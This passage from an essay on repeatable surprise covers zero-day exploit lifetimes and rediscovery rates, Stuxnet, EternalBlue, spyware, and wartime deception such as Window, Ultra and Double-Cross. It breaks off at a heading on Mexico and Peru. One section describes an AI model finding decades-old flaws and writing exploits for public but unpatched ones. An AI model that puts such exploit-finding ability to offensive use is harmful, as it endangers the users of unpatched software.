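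### Three ways to measure a lifetime

Ablon and Bogart had rare access to the records of a private group they called BUSBY, which had found more than 200 zero-days between 2002 and 2016. They estimated that a flaw lasted an average of 6.9 years from the day the group found it until the public learned of it. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than 1.51 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. Because over half of the flaws were still secret when the data ended, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 5.4 to 8.8 years.

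Exploits for any one type of flaw or software did not clearly last longer than others, though there may have been too few cases to detect a difference. Exploits that the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, perhaps because the sellers or other customers also knew about the flaws.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study of one group's exploits, also reports the collision rate, which is the share of secretly held flaws that others find independently in a given period. In a typical year, others found and disclosed 5.76% of the group's flaws. The rate was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the whole 14 years, so a group that never checks its stock may be holding many exploits that are no longer secret.

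The annual rate of 5.76% looks low beside the average lifetime of 6.9 years. If flaws came to light at a constant rate, that lifetime would mean losing about 13% of them a year. Part of the gap is probably due to the group's own researchers disclosing some of their flaws. The 5.76% is also a median, so a few bad years would not raise it.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,649 flaws in four widely used products and counted how often more than one person had reported the same flaw. The overall rate was 10.1%, ranging from 2.4% for the encryption software OpenSSL to 21.9% for Google's Android phone system. They put the likely rate at 10–15%, higher than earlier estimates of 1–6%.

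In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras searched records from 11 million computers for attacks that used a flaw before its public disclosure. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure.

| Study | Flaws | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | Over 200 held by one private group | Time from discovery to public knowledge | 6.9 years on average |
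| Ablon and Bogart | The same group's flaws | Share that others found and disclosed in a year | 5.76% |
| Herr, Schneier and Morris | 2,649 reported to the makers of four products | Share that more than one person reported | 10.1% |
| Bilge and Dumitras | 18 used in real attacks | Time from first known attack to disclosure | 312 days on average |

Herr and his colleagues studied only flaws that somebody had already reported, so all of them were possible to find. The products they studied were also popular targets for researchers, many of whom hoped for a reward. The private group's stock included flaws that nobody else ever found, which lowers its collision rate. Ablon and Bogart suggest that the group may also have searched differently, since automatic testing often finds different flaws than an expert does by reading the code.

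Both collision rates leave out people who find a flaw and keep quiet, so they may understate how often two governments hold the same flaw. That overlap matters most to a government deciding whether to tell the maker.

Bilge and Dumitras's average of 312 days is shorter than RAND's 6.9 years mainly because they count from the first known attack, and an attacker could have held the exploit for years before that. Their data also include only attacks that were eventually discovered, so the true average is higher if undiscovered exploits lasted longer. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the 312 days are evidence of stealth, whereas RAND's figures bear mainly on persistence. Bilge and Dumitras have only 18 cases, but these are enough to show that attackers can often keep using a zero-day for months.

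### Stuxnet and EternalBlue

Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have built, used four zero-days in Microsoft Windows to reach computers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It made the centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while showing the operators normal readings. In late 2009 and early 2010, Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. The operators could see the machines breaking, but centrifuges of this type often broke anyway. A Belarusian security firm discovered the worm only in June 2010, after it had spread to computers outside the plant. Microsoft patched the four flaws between August and December.

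The damage did not last long. The Washington Post reported in 2011 that international inspectors' cameras had recorded Iranian workers replacing the centrifuges almost as fast as they removed them. American officials claimed the sabotage had delayed Iran's programme by up to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher who assessed the attack in 2013, thought the effect was much smaller, because Iran kept increasing its output of enriched uranium.

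The security firm Kaspersky reported in 2015 that an older worm had been using two of Stuxnet's zero-days since 2008. A computing magazine had described another in 2009, but Microsoft didn't fix it until after Stuxnet appeared. Microsoft's first patch for the flaw that let Stuxnet spread on USB sticks was incomplete, and the company had to issue another in 2015.

EternalBlue, an NSA exploit, attacked the part of Windows that shares files between computers. In 2017 The Washington Post reported that the agency had used it for more than five years and had debated whether it was too dangerous to keep. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the exploit. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and a month later an unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit.

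On 12 May a worm called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking their files and demanding payment. The United States later blamed North Korea. On 27 June Russian military hackers used EternalBlue again in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread around the world and caused about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. By then the patch had been available for more than three months and WannaCry had been in the news for six weeks, but the victims had not installed the patch everywhere. NotPetya also used stolen passwords to infect patched machines, so not all of its success was due to EternalBlue.

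The victim of an exploit can also learn to use it. In 2019 the security firm Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using versions of NSA hacking tools since March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published the originals. Symantec thought the group had probably rebuilt the tools from traces of an attack it had observed. If so, the NSA lost its monopoly on the tools by using them, although it kept the flaws secret from Microsoft for another year.

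### How attackers replace lost exploits

A patch may block the route an attacker used without correcting the underlying mistake, so attackers can look for another route to much the same flaw. Maddie Stone of Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, studied the 18 that attackers were known to have used in the first half of 2022. At least nine were variants of flaws that software makers had already patched, and four of those were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in 2021.

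Something similar happened in July 2025, when Microsoft patched two flaws in SharePoint, its program for sharing documents within an organisation. Attackers got round the patches within two weeks. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, at least two groups used one of the resulting zero-days before Microsoft patched it, and three more used it afterwards. *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* (2026) lists both zero-days among the ten flaws that attackers targeted most often in 2025.

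Spyware companies replace their exploits as part of their business. Court documents from WhatsApp's lawsuit against the Israeli firm NSO Group describe three successive methods of infecting phones through the messaging app. WhatsApp blocked the first in 2018, but NSO had another by February 2019. WhatsApp blocked that one in May and sued in October. NSO still built a third and kept using it until some time after May 2020. WhatsApp knew who was attacking it and roughly how, but it did not know which flaw NSO would use next. This is a fairly good counterexample to the strong form of the claim that surprise works only once, though NSO had to find a new method each time.

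Attackers worldwide also seem able to replace the zero-days they lose. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) at Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. For the first time, they attributed more of these to spyware companies than to traditional state espionage groups. If defenders were exhausting the supply of usable flaws, the total should be falling. But the count includes only detected zero-days, so it may also reflect how hard researchers looked and how well attackers hid.

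Replacing an exploit seems to be getting harder in some products. Charrier and colleagues found that spyware makers sometimes had to combine three or more flaws to break into a phone, because phone makers had added layers of protection. They also found that web browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days, a marked fall from 2021 and 2022. They think better protection explains part of this fall, though attackers may also have become harder to observe.

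An attacker can use one break-in to prepare the next. In 2025 spies linked to China used BRICKSTORM to enter technology companies and steal documents that may have included source code, the human-readable text of a program. Charrier and colleagues warn that the spies could search this code for new flaws and then attack the companies' customers, but they do not identify any zero-day found this way.

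### Does AI expose secret flaws sooner?

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that turned out to be very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how the team gave the model a program and asked it to look for a security flaw, with no further human help. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program that researchers had tested heavily.

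The search that found the OpenBSD flaw involved about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. The price matters more for secrecy than the age of the flaws. Nobody knows whether an intelligence service already held the OpenBSD flaw, but if Anthropic could find it for so little money, others with a similar model could soon do so too.

Anthropic initially withheld the model from the public and started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners a chance to repair important software before attackers had similar tools. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update from late May, reports that Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

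If a spy agency secretly held any of these flaws, it loses them as users install the patches. But finding flaws is now much faster than fixing them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and the maintainers had patched only 75, partly because the reports were recent. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Independent checks give a less impressive picture. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public records about five months after the project began. He counted 26,153 claimed findings. The main list showed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Of the findings they had assessed, maintainers rated 51% as serious, compared with 92% in the model's ratings. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing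 Update*, also found the data suspicious and denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. If he is right about the other models, secret flaws are more likely to be discovered, because many more people can search for them.

The best evidence that exploits now stay secret for less time comes from people who receive bug reports. Willy Tarreau, a developer who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, wrote in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026) that the team had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. By early 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct. It had also started to get duplicate reports every day, with different people reporting the same bug, which he said had never happened before.

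By May the duplicates were a serious burden, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux ...*. Torvalds, Linux's creator, blamed people running the same AI tools on the same code. The kernel's developers now require anyone who finds a bug with AI to report it publicly, because they assume others will find it too.

These duplicates don't give a collision rate for secret exploits, because Linux is unusually exposed (anyone can read its code) and a spy agency may hold flaws that the popular tools miss. As a rough measure, Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. They make up 9% of the 202 flaws listed as fixed but less than 1% of all 2,736 findings, most of which nobody had yet fixed. Some maintainers may have removed a flaw by accident, so some of the 18 may not be independent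 discoveries.

A higher collision rate would most hurt attacks that need several flaws at once. Suppose an attack needs four, and others find each one independently. At RAND's rate of about 6% a year, there is a 79% chance that all four are still secret after a year. At 15%, the top of the range that Herr and his colleagues gave, the chance falls to 52%, and at 30% it falls to 24%. An attacker that expects such losses should use its exploits earlier or keep more spares.

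No published study appears to have repeated RAND's measurement on exploits found since 2016. Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022) measured the time from a programmer's mistake to its fix in open-source programs and found an average of about four years, from around two in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, to seven in OpenSSL. These figures don't measure how long anyone had secretly known about the flaws. RAND's figure of 6.9 years is best read as a historical average. A new measurement would probably give a shorter life for flaws in popular open-source software, though the duplicate reports aren't enough to estimate how much shorter.

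### How fast attackers use disclosed flaws

Faster discovery threatens attackers who keep a flaw secret, but it helps those who wait for others to disclose flaws. AI can compare a patched program with the old version and work out what the patch corrected, so more patches give attackers more clues. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could write working exploits for flaws that were public but not yet widely patched.

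Several measures suggest that attackers have been getting faster, but the measures differ on how much. Google's estimate of the average time to exploit a flaw was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security. By 2025, according to Kutscher, it had fallen to about minus seven days, meaning that on average the attack came a week before the patch. A few very early attacks can make the average negative even when most attacks come after the patch. If attackers used nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the average would be minus seven days.

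Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, measured the time from a flaw's publication to its use in an attack instead. For flaws that attackers were first known to have used in the first half of 2026, the median was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Yet the share used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. Attackers used about 200 newly published flaws within a month, roughly the same number as in earlier periods, but the total number of published flaws had risen by 45% in six months, so each new flaw was less likely to be attacked early.

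TechRadar's *Claude Mythos turns years of security research into 20-hour AI exploits* cites a much steeper fall, from 2.3 years in 2018 to about 20 hours in 2026, estimated by a project called the Zero Day Clock. Twenty hours and 80 days cannot both be typical of the same set of flaws. There is good evidence that some attackers have become faster, but it does not show that most disclosed flaws are now attacked within a day.

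AI may also shorten the time between a private report and the patch, when a flaw is supposed to remain secret. Software makers usually get up to 90 days to prepare a fix. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, who heard roughly what an unpublished flaw was about and used his own AI agents to find it before the patch came out. This is a single case in open-source software, but it suggests makers may have to hide even the general subject of a report.

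Defenders have so far made more visible use of AI than attackers have. Of the 1,061 AI-discovered flaws that Garrity could identify, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other recent flaws. But that count includes only disclosed flaws, and an attacker who finds one with AI has a strong reason to keep it secret. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit from an attacker that the company believes was developed with AI. The attacker had planned to use it on a large scale, but Google found it first and may have prevented the attack.

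## Which kinds of surprise can be used again?

A surprise resource lasts longer when the victim learns little from each use. An attacker can keep using a zero-day, for example, until somebody works out how the break-ins happen. A secret weapon is usually expendable, because its first use shows the victim what to guard against. A renewable source can surprise the victim again, either because the victim misses the cause or because the owner can replace what it lost.

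| Source | What a use shows the victim | What ends its usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Secret weapon | That the weapon exists, and often how it works | A countermeasure |
| Broken code | That a plan failed, but not why | A new code |
| Trusted double agent | That one report was wrong, or nothing at all | Loss of trust in the agent |
| False alarm | That no attack came | A victim that responds to every alarm |

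A military can sometimes limit what its enemy learns from a weapon. From January 1943 American ships fired anti-aircraft shells with a fuse that set them off near an aircraft. Any that failed to explode sank into the sea. The Allies did not let their armies fire these shells at German ground troops until December 1944, because the Germans could have picked up a dud and copied it.

### Window and the fear of imitation

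Window was the British codename for chaff, the metal strips that bombers dropped to confuse radar. The British cut each strip to about half the radar's wavelength, so that it reflected the signal strongly and a bundle of strips looked like an aircraft on the screen. According to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, Britain held it back because the Germans might copy it and use it against British radar. Germany had thought of the same device and left it unused for the same reason. Both sides therefore knew the method, but neither knew whether or when the other would use it.

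By the summer of 1943 the German bomber force had shrunk, and British experts expected Window to cut Britain's bomber losses by more than a third. The government agreed to use it as soon as the Germans could no longer endanger the landings in Sicily by copying it. On the night of 24 July, bombers dropped about 40 tonnes of foil on the way to Hamburg. British listeners heard German ground controllers arguing with their pilots.

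| Date in 1943 | Target | Bombers sent | Lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March to 24 July | Mainly the Ruhr | 18,506 (all raids) | 872 | 4.7% |
| 24 July | Hamburg | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
| 27 July | Hamburg | 787 | 17 | 2.2% |
| 29 July | Hamburg | 777 | 28 | 3.6% |
| 2 August | Hamburg | 740 | 30 | 4.1% |
| 23 August | Berlin | 727 | 56 | 7.7% |

The first three Hamburg raids are the best comparison because the target and the size of the force barely changed. Over those five days, the loss rate more than doubled. A thunderstorm caused some of the losses on 2 August. Berlin was further away and more heavily defended, so the last row does not show that Window had become useless.

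The Germans recovered quickly because they could fight without radar to guide each fighter to a bomber. A few weeks earlier they had begun to send single-engined fighters over the target, where pilots could see the bombers by the light of fires and searchlights. Controllers also broadcast a running commentary that led other fighters into the stream of bombers. By early 1944 many night fighters had a radar with a longer wavelength, which the existing strips hardly affected, and some could home in on the bombers' own radar signals. On 30 March Britain lost 95 of the 795 bombers it sent to Nuremberg.

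Britain regained some of the advantage by luck when a German night fighter landed in England by mistake in July 1944. The British examined its radar and cut longer strips to match. Window was also useful in a new deception after the Germans knew about it. On the night before the Normandy landings, bombers dropped it in a precise pattern, so that slowly advancing clouds of foil looked on radar like fleets approaching other parts of the coast.

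Britain probably waited too long to use Window. If Window had saved a third of the bombers lost between March and July 1943, about 290 more aircraft would have survived. This is an upper estimate, because the Germans would have started to adapt within days. But the German bombers that dropped their own foil over Britain the following winter were too few to gain much from it.

### Cover for Ultra

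Ultra was the Allies' name for intelligence from the enemy's most secure codes. Much of it came from messages German forces enciphered on the Enigma machine. The Allies used Ultra from 1940 until the end of the war without the Germans discovering the source. *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a report by USCIB, the board that oversaw American codebreaking after the war, reprints the March 1944 rules that protected Ultra.

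A commander who learned of a particular target from Ultra could not attack it until aircraft or troops had also reconnoitred it. If bombers then sank a ship, the survivors had probably seen the reconnaissance aircraft and could blame it for the attack. Orders to units outside the secret could not give the exact time or place of an enemy operation, or name a ship identified through Ultra. Pilots could learn only details that might have come from another source. Under the rules, a momentary tactical advantage did not justify any risk to Ultra.

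Staff officers disguised the source of their intelligence in many ways. They attributed it to prisoners, direction finding or simpler codes that the Germans expected the Allies to break. When Allied aircraft were attacking villages behind the German front every day, staff officers could add a village where a German division was assembling to the next list of targets.

The American navy told the captains who hunted German submarines that its estimates of their positions came from direction finding. USCIB reports that the Germans concluded the Allies had new or much better long-range detectors. This was a reasonable conclusion, because Allied radar and direction finding had improved. In the summer of 1943 the German navy told its submarines to switch off a radar-warning receiver because it believed the receiver's emissions were giving them away. A wrong explanation can thus lead the victim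 to give up a useful device while the real weakness remains.

Few people received Ultra. The U.S. War Department (1943) and the British codebreakers agreed to pass such intelligence to field commanders only through special channels. It rarely went below the level of an army, and at a headquarters it normally went only to the commander and a few senior officers. Anyone who had known the secret well was supposed to avoid posts where the enemy might capture him.

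This protection made the intelligence less useful. Early in the war, the British disguised decrypts as reports from secret agents. Some readers guessed the truth and were careless with it, while others threw the reports away as the work of "untrustworthy scoundrels". In 1944–45 the French First Army, which was not allowed to know about Ultra, protested for about six months that the Americans were underestimating the Germans facing it. The Americans put the Germans at a quarter of the French army's strength, but the French believed they were four times as strong.

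The congressional inquiry into Pearl Harbor blamed a similar excess of secrecy. It found that Washington had apparently treated its ability to read Japanese codes as more important than the information in the messages, so many officials never saw them.

The most famous example of a sacrifice made to protect a secret is probably false. In this story, Winston Churchill let German bombers destroy Coventry in November 1940 because defending it would have exposed Ultra. Axelrod noted that the writer Anthony Cave Brown believed this, while the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn disputed it. According to Ghost Bombers, a history website, the British worked out by mid-afternoon that German navigation beams crossed over Coventry, then ordered their prepared response, which included an attack on the transmitters in France.

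Cover was only one reason Ultra lasted. German investigators suspected a leak several times, but they thought there were too many possible Enigma settings for anyone to search. The codebreakers also had to keep finding new settings, which usually changed every day. In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic submarines a more complex version of the machine, and for about ten months the Allies could read very little of their traffic. The Allies recovered because they still had the staff and machines, and had captured new documents from a sinking submarine.

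### Agents who survived their biggest lie

During the war MI5, Britain's domestic security service, controlled practically every German agent in the country through what it called the Double-Cross system. Some agents gave themselves up and others changed sides after their arrest. When Wulf Schmidt parachuted into England in September 1940, MI5 already knew he was coming because another captured agent had revealed it. Each capture could therefore help with the next, and the Germans kept supplying new agents. MI5 at first used the agents to catch spies and only later saw how much they could do for deception. The agents built the Germans' trust by sending information that was mostly true but harmless.

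MI5's *Agent GARBO* describes Juan Pujol, a Spaniard codenamed GARBO, as a major contributor to the success of the Normandy landings. He sent the Germans reports from 27 sub-agents, all of whom he and MI5 had invented. Shortly before the landings, he sent a genuine warning. MI5 had timed it so that it could make no military difference, according to Thames & Hudson's *GARBO*. The warning helped make the Germans trust him on 9 June, when he told them that Normandy was a diversion and the main attack would come near Calais.

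D-Day Info, a website about the landings, says that 62 of GARBO's reports reached the German high command, which was still holding back the divisions near Calais in July. General Erwin Rommel wanted to move troops from there to Normandy, but according to The Cipher Brief's *Bodyguard of Lies*, his superior, Gerd von Rundstedt, overruled him. GARBO was only partly responsible for keeping the divisions there. Fake radio traffic supported the same deception, and the Germans had already expected an attack near Calais because it was the shortest sea crossing.

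When no landing came at Calais, his controllers had an explanation ready. They claimed that the Allies had sent the troops intended for Calais to Normandy as reinforcements because the fighting there had gone so badly. The Germans could go on believing that his reports had been true when he sent them. Germany awarded him the Iron Cross that summer, and Britain gave him a medal in December. Schmidt was still misleading the German navy about minefields in 1945.

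Yet one angry person could have ended the system. The National WWII Museum's *Secret Agents, Secret Armies* says the agent who came closest to wrecking the Normandy deception was Nathalie Sergueiev, codenamed TREASURE. In December 1943 she refused to keep sending false reports because quarantine rules had separated her from her dog. She had also arranged a secret signal to tell her German controller that the British had caught her, and she told MI5 about it only weeks before the landings. The National Archives' *Spy Garbo* describes how GARBO's wife grew homesick and lonely in England, where MI5 opposed her making Spanish friends. In 1943 she threatened to expose her husband at the Spanish embassy, and MI5 staged his arrest to keep her quiet.

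### Rules for repeatable deception

In the late 1970s the CIA lacked expertise on deception and hired consultants to study it. One result was *Deception Maxims* (1980), which set out ten rules. Whaley was one of its four authors.

Its best-known rule is that strengthening a belief the victim already holds is easier than creating a new one. Such deceptions can work repeatedly partly because the victim has its own reasons for the belief, which remain after one false report is exposed. Another rule is that deception becomes harder as the victim gains more sources of information, but more convincing as the deceiver controls more of them. MI5 benefited from such control because its agents could confirm one another's stories.

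The study also recommends checking whether the victim believes the lie. The British could do this by reading German messages through Ultra, which made their double agents more valuable. Other rules are to save the best means of deception for important occasions, which the study credits to Axelrod, and to leave the most revealing parts of a plan until last. Deceivers must also watch for harm to their own side, as when British officers threw away real decrypts.

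Defenders can miss a change that happens gradually. In early 1942 the Germans jammed British coastal radar a little more each day, so operators blamed the interference on atmospheric conditions. On 12 February, under much stronger jamming, two German battleships sailed through the English Channel. The British did not recognise them until the ships were approaching the Strait of Dover.

Much of the study's evidence came from historical cases like those in Whaley's collection, which contains few failed deceptions. The evidence therefore supports the rules better as descriptions of successful deceptions than as predictions of how often a new deception will work.

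### Signals, noise and false alarms

Roberta Wohlstetter, in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), compared the warnings before the attack to signals in a noisy room. A signal is evidence that points to a particular danger, and noise is the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. After the attack, it was easy to see which signals had mattered, but beforehand the Americans also had evidence of Japanese plans against Malaya, the Philippines and the Soviet Union, much of it correct.

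More sensitive warning does not necessarily solve this problem. Suppose an enemy attacks on one day in 1,000, and a warning system raises the alarm on 90% of attack days and 1% of ordinary days. The chance that an alarm is real is

0.001 × 0.90 / (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 8.3%

After a surprise, the victim makes the system more sensitive, so that it catches 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary days. It now misses far fewer attacks, but only 1.9% of its alarms are real.

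If mobilising costs 1 and being ready for an attack saves 20, the victim should mobilise only when the chance of attack is above 5%. It was right to act on the old alarms, but it would lose money by acting on all the new ones. If it cannot tell strong warnings from weak ones, it may sensibly ignore an alarm that turns out to be real. A country can therefore become easier to surprise by trying to learn from the last attack. Better intelligence avoids the problem if it catches more attacks without raising more false alarms.

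An enemy can cause false alarms cheaply by holding exercises near the border, as Egypt did before October 1973. The victim must either pay to mobilise each time or get used to doing nothing. It also cannot always tell which alarms were false. If it mobilises and no attack comes, the enemy may never have meant to attack, or the mobilisation may have deterred it.

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Surprise Despite Warning* (1980) that most victims of major surprise attacks had some warning and failed to respond to it in time. Leaders wait for firmer evidence, and they worry about the expense of mobilising or the risk of provoking the enemy. Stalin had many warnings of the German invasion in June 1941 but kept his frontier armies from preparing fully, partly because he feared giving Hitler a pretext. An attacker can exploit this reluctance repeatedly, because leaders who know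 about it still face the same expense and risk when they mobilise. Betts concluded that better intelligence could not eliminate such failures and that states should prepare to survive them.

Victims tend to guard against the method used last. Suppose an attacker has two methods and the defender can block only one at a time. If the defender always blocks the one used last, the attacker can switch every time and never be blocked. A defender who chooses at random will block half the attacks on average. In August 1942 the Allies lost heavily in a raid on the French port of Dieppe, which strengthened the German belief that an invasion would have to begin by seizing a port. The Germans fortified the ports, and in 1944 the Allies landed on open beaches and brought artificial harbours with them.

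### Producing new surprises

Even a well-kept stock of secrets runs out as it is used. A country that has ten and uses four a year will have none left after two and a half years. An organisation that can find or invent new ones may keep surprising its opponent for as long as it stays ahead, as drone makers and spyware companies try to do. If it introduces four new methods a year and each works well for six months, it will have an average of two effective methods at any time. If the opponent learns to adapt in three months, the average drops to one unless the organisation doubles its output.

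The need for testing limits the supply of new secret weapons, because a new weapon often fails in ways its designers did not expect, and realistic tests are hard to hide. Before the Second World War, the American navy kept the magnetic exploder of its torpedoes so secret that most crews never trained with it. The navy also hardly ever tested the device against a real ship, so crews found its faults in battle.

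Production takes time too, and commanders may not want to wait for it. When the British first used tanks in September 1916, they had only about 50 at the front. These revealed the weapon to the Germans but were too few to break their line. A large force also has to learn a new method, so instructors, officers and eventually thousands of soldiers know about it. An organisation can keep the date and the target from them until the last moment, as Egypt did, but it cannot train them on equipment they have never seen.

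The risk of a leak grows with every person who knows the secret. If each of n people has an independent chance q of revealing it in a year, the chance that it survives the year is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in 1,000, a secret shared by 100 people has a 90% chance of surviving the year, and one shared by 1,000 people has a 37% chance. Dividing the work so that most people know only a small part lowers the risk, but it also makes them less able to notice mistakes or combine ideas.

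About 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, by the end of the war. If each had had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of giving the secret to the Germans, there would have been less than a 1% chance of keeping it for five years with that many staff. Strict rules, divided work and loyalty must have made the real risk much smaller. There was still at least one serious leak. John Cairncross, who worked there, passed decrypts to the Soviet Union, which was fighting Germany and had its own reasons to keep quiet.

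## Has anyone surprised the same opponent again and again?

A double agent can fool the same enemy for years, but most of the individual lies gain very little. It is much rarer for one side to surprise the same opponent repeatedly when each surprise is large enough to affect a war. Germany in 1940–41, Napoleon from 1796 to 1809, the Spanish in Mexico and Peru, and Israel from 2024 to 2026 all had long runs of success, but the Germans and the Spanish mostly surprised new opponents. Austria (against Napoleon) and Iran (against Israel) are more telling cases, because each had time to study an earlier defeat and was still surprised in a similar way.

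### Germany's new victims

Germany opened five campaigns with a surprise in less than fifteen months. On 9 April 1940 it invaded Denmark and Norway, sending warships past the much stronger British navy to land troops the same morning at ports as far north as Narvik. The offensive that broke through at Sedan followed in May. It began with a new trick, when about 80 engineers landed in gliders on the roof of Eben-Emael, a Belgian fort with roughly ten times as many defenders, and disabled its guns with a secret type of explosive charge. In March 1941 General Erwin Rommel attacked the British in Libya. On 6 April Germany invaded Yugoslavia and Greece, ten days after a coup in Belgrade led Hitler to order the attack on Yugoslavia. It invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June.

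Most of these victims had never faced a German attack in this war. Britain was the main exception, and it made a different mistake each time. In April 1940 the British expected Germany to react to the mines they were laying off Norway. But when the German fleet moved north, the Admiralty thought it was trying to break out into the Atlantic. The Admiralty unloaded the soldiers who were waiting aboard cruisers to occupy Norwegian ports, and sent the cruisers to join the hunt. In Libya the British misjudged the timing. They did not expect Rommel to attack before May, and his own superiors had told him to wait.

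The Soviet Union had watched all these campaigns. Germany falsely explained the troops massing in Poland as preparation for an invasion of England. Whaley argued in *Codeword BARBAROSSA* (1973) that the most effective false story was that Hitler would make demands before attacking. This was easy to believe because he had done so with Czechoslovakia and Poland, and Stalin seems to have waited for an ultimatum that never came. On the first day of the invasion, German aircraft destroyed about 1,200 Soviet planes, most of them on the ground.

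The British learned to counter one of the new methods, airborne assault. In May 1941 their codebreakers told the commander on Crete when German paratroopers would land and roughly where. The Germans still took the island, but about 4,000 of them died or went missing. The paratroopers' commander, Kurt Student, later recalled Hitler telling him that such troops depended entirely on surprise, which was now exhausted. Germany never again tried an airborne assault on that scale. The British and Americans, however, concluded from Crete that airborne assaults could still work, and they landed airborne divisions in Normandy three years later.

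Germany's run ended when it attacked the Soviet Union. The Soviets saw through the deception no better than the earlier victims had, but their country was large enough to hold out until it could recover.

### Napoleon and the Austrians

Austria fought four wars against Napoleon between 1796 and 1809 and lost them all. In three of them he used much the same plan, holding the Austrians' attention in front while he moved his army across their line of retreat. In May 1796 he crossed the river Po at Piacenza, far behind the Austrian line. In 1800 he crossed the Alps into the rear of an Austrian army besieging Genoa. In the autumn of 1805 he marched about 200,000 men to the Danube, most of them from the Channel coast, while his cavalry showed itself in the Black Forest, where the Austrian general Karl Mack expected him. The French crossed the river behind Mack, who surrendered at Ulm on 20 October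 with about 25,000 men.

By 1805 the Austrians knew this manoeuvre from experience, but they still had to guess where Napoleon would use it, and the organisation of his army made that harder. He had divided it into corps, each with its own infantry, cavalry and artillery and strong enough to fight alone for about a day. The corps marched on separate roads, which let them move quickly and find food over a wide area. A scout who found one corps learned little about where they would all meet.

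The Austrians had years between wars to adapt, but used them badly. Archduke Charles, the emperor's brother, began to reform the army after 1801 but lost influence to rivals at court. Mack then reorganised the infantry a few months before the war of 1805, so many officers set out with units they had never commanded. Some of the French advantage was also hard to copy without a revolution, which the Austrian emperor did not want. French commanders could let soldiers spread out to forage and lose fewer to desertion than the Austrians would, and the French promoted officers with less regard to birth.

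Prussia had not fought France since 1795. Napoleon's forces defeated it at Jena and Auerstedt on 14 October 1806, and most of its army surrendered within a month. But Napoleon had made a serious mistake in thinking he faced the main Prussian army at Jena. Marshal Louis-Nicolas Davout was fighting it about 20 km away with fewer than half as many men. Davout won, and the campaign was remembered as another Napoleonic triumph. Napoleon had also depended on a subordinate at Marengo in June 1800, when an Austrian attack caught him with his army scattered. He avoided defeat because a general he had sent away came back in time.

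In April 1809 the Austrians struck first, earlier than Napoleon had expected. Archduke Charles, the Austrian commander, had enlarged the army, created a militia and, a few weeks before the attack, organized the army into corps. Napoleon hurried from Paris and drove Charles back across the Danube in five days of fighting. But in May, when Napoleon tried to cross the river near Vienna, the Austrians attacked while part of his army was still on the other side, and sent heavy barges downstream to smash his bridge. He had to retreat. He won at Wagram in July with the larger army, but lost over 30,000 men, and the Austrians left the field in good order.

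The historian Robert Epstein saw 1809 as the point when enemy armies had become similar enough to Napoleon's that one battle could no longer destroy an army. This was only partly because the Austrians had learned. Many of Napoleon's best troops were also in Spain, and he had replaced them with recruits and German allies.

His enemies took seventeen years, until 1813, to find a more complete answer. By then Prussia had reformed its army under General Gerhard von Scharnhorst, and Russia and Austria had rejoined the war. The allies agreed to retreat whenever Napoleon himself approached and to attack his marshals instead. This plan required them only to find out where he was, not to predict his next move. Between 23 August and 6 September they won four battles against French forces but lost the only one he commanded, at Dresden. In October they combined their armies and defeated him at Leipzig.

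### Seizing the ruler in Mexico and Peru

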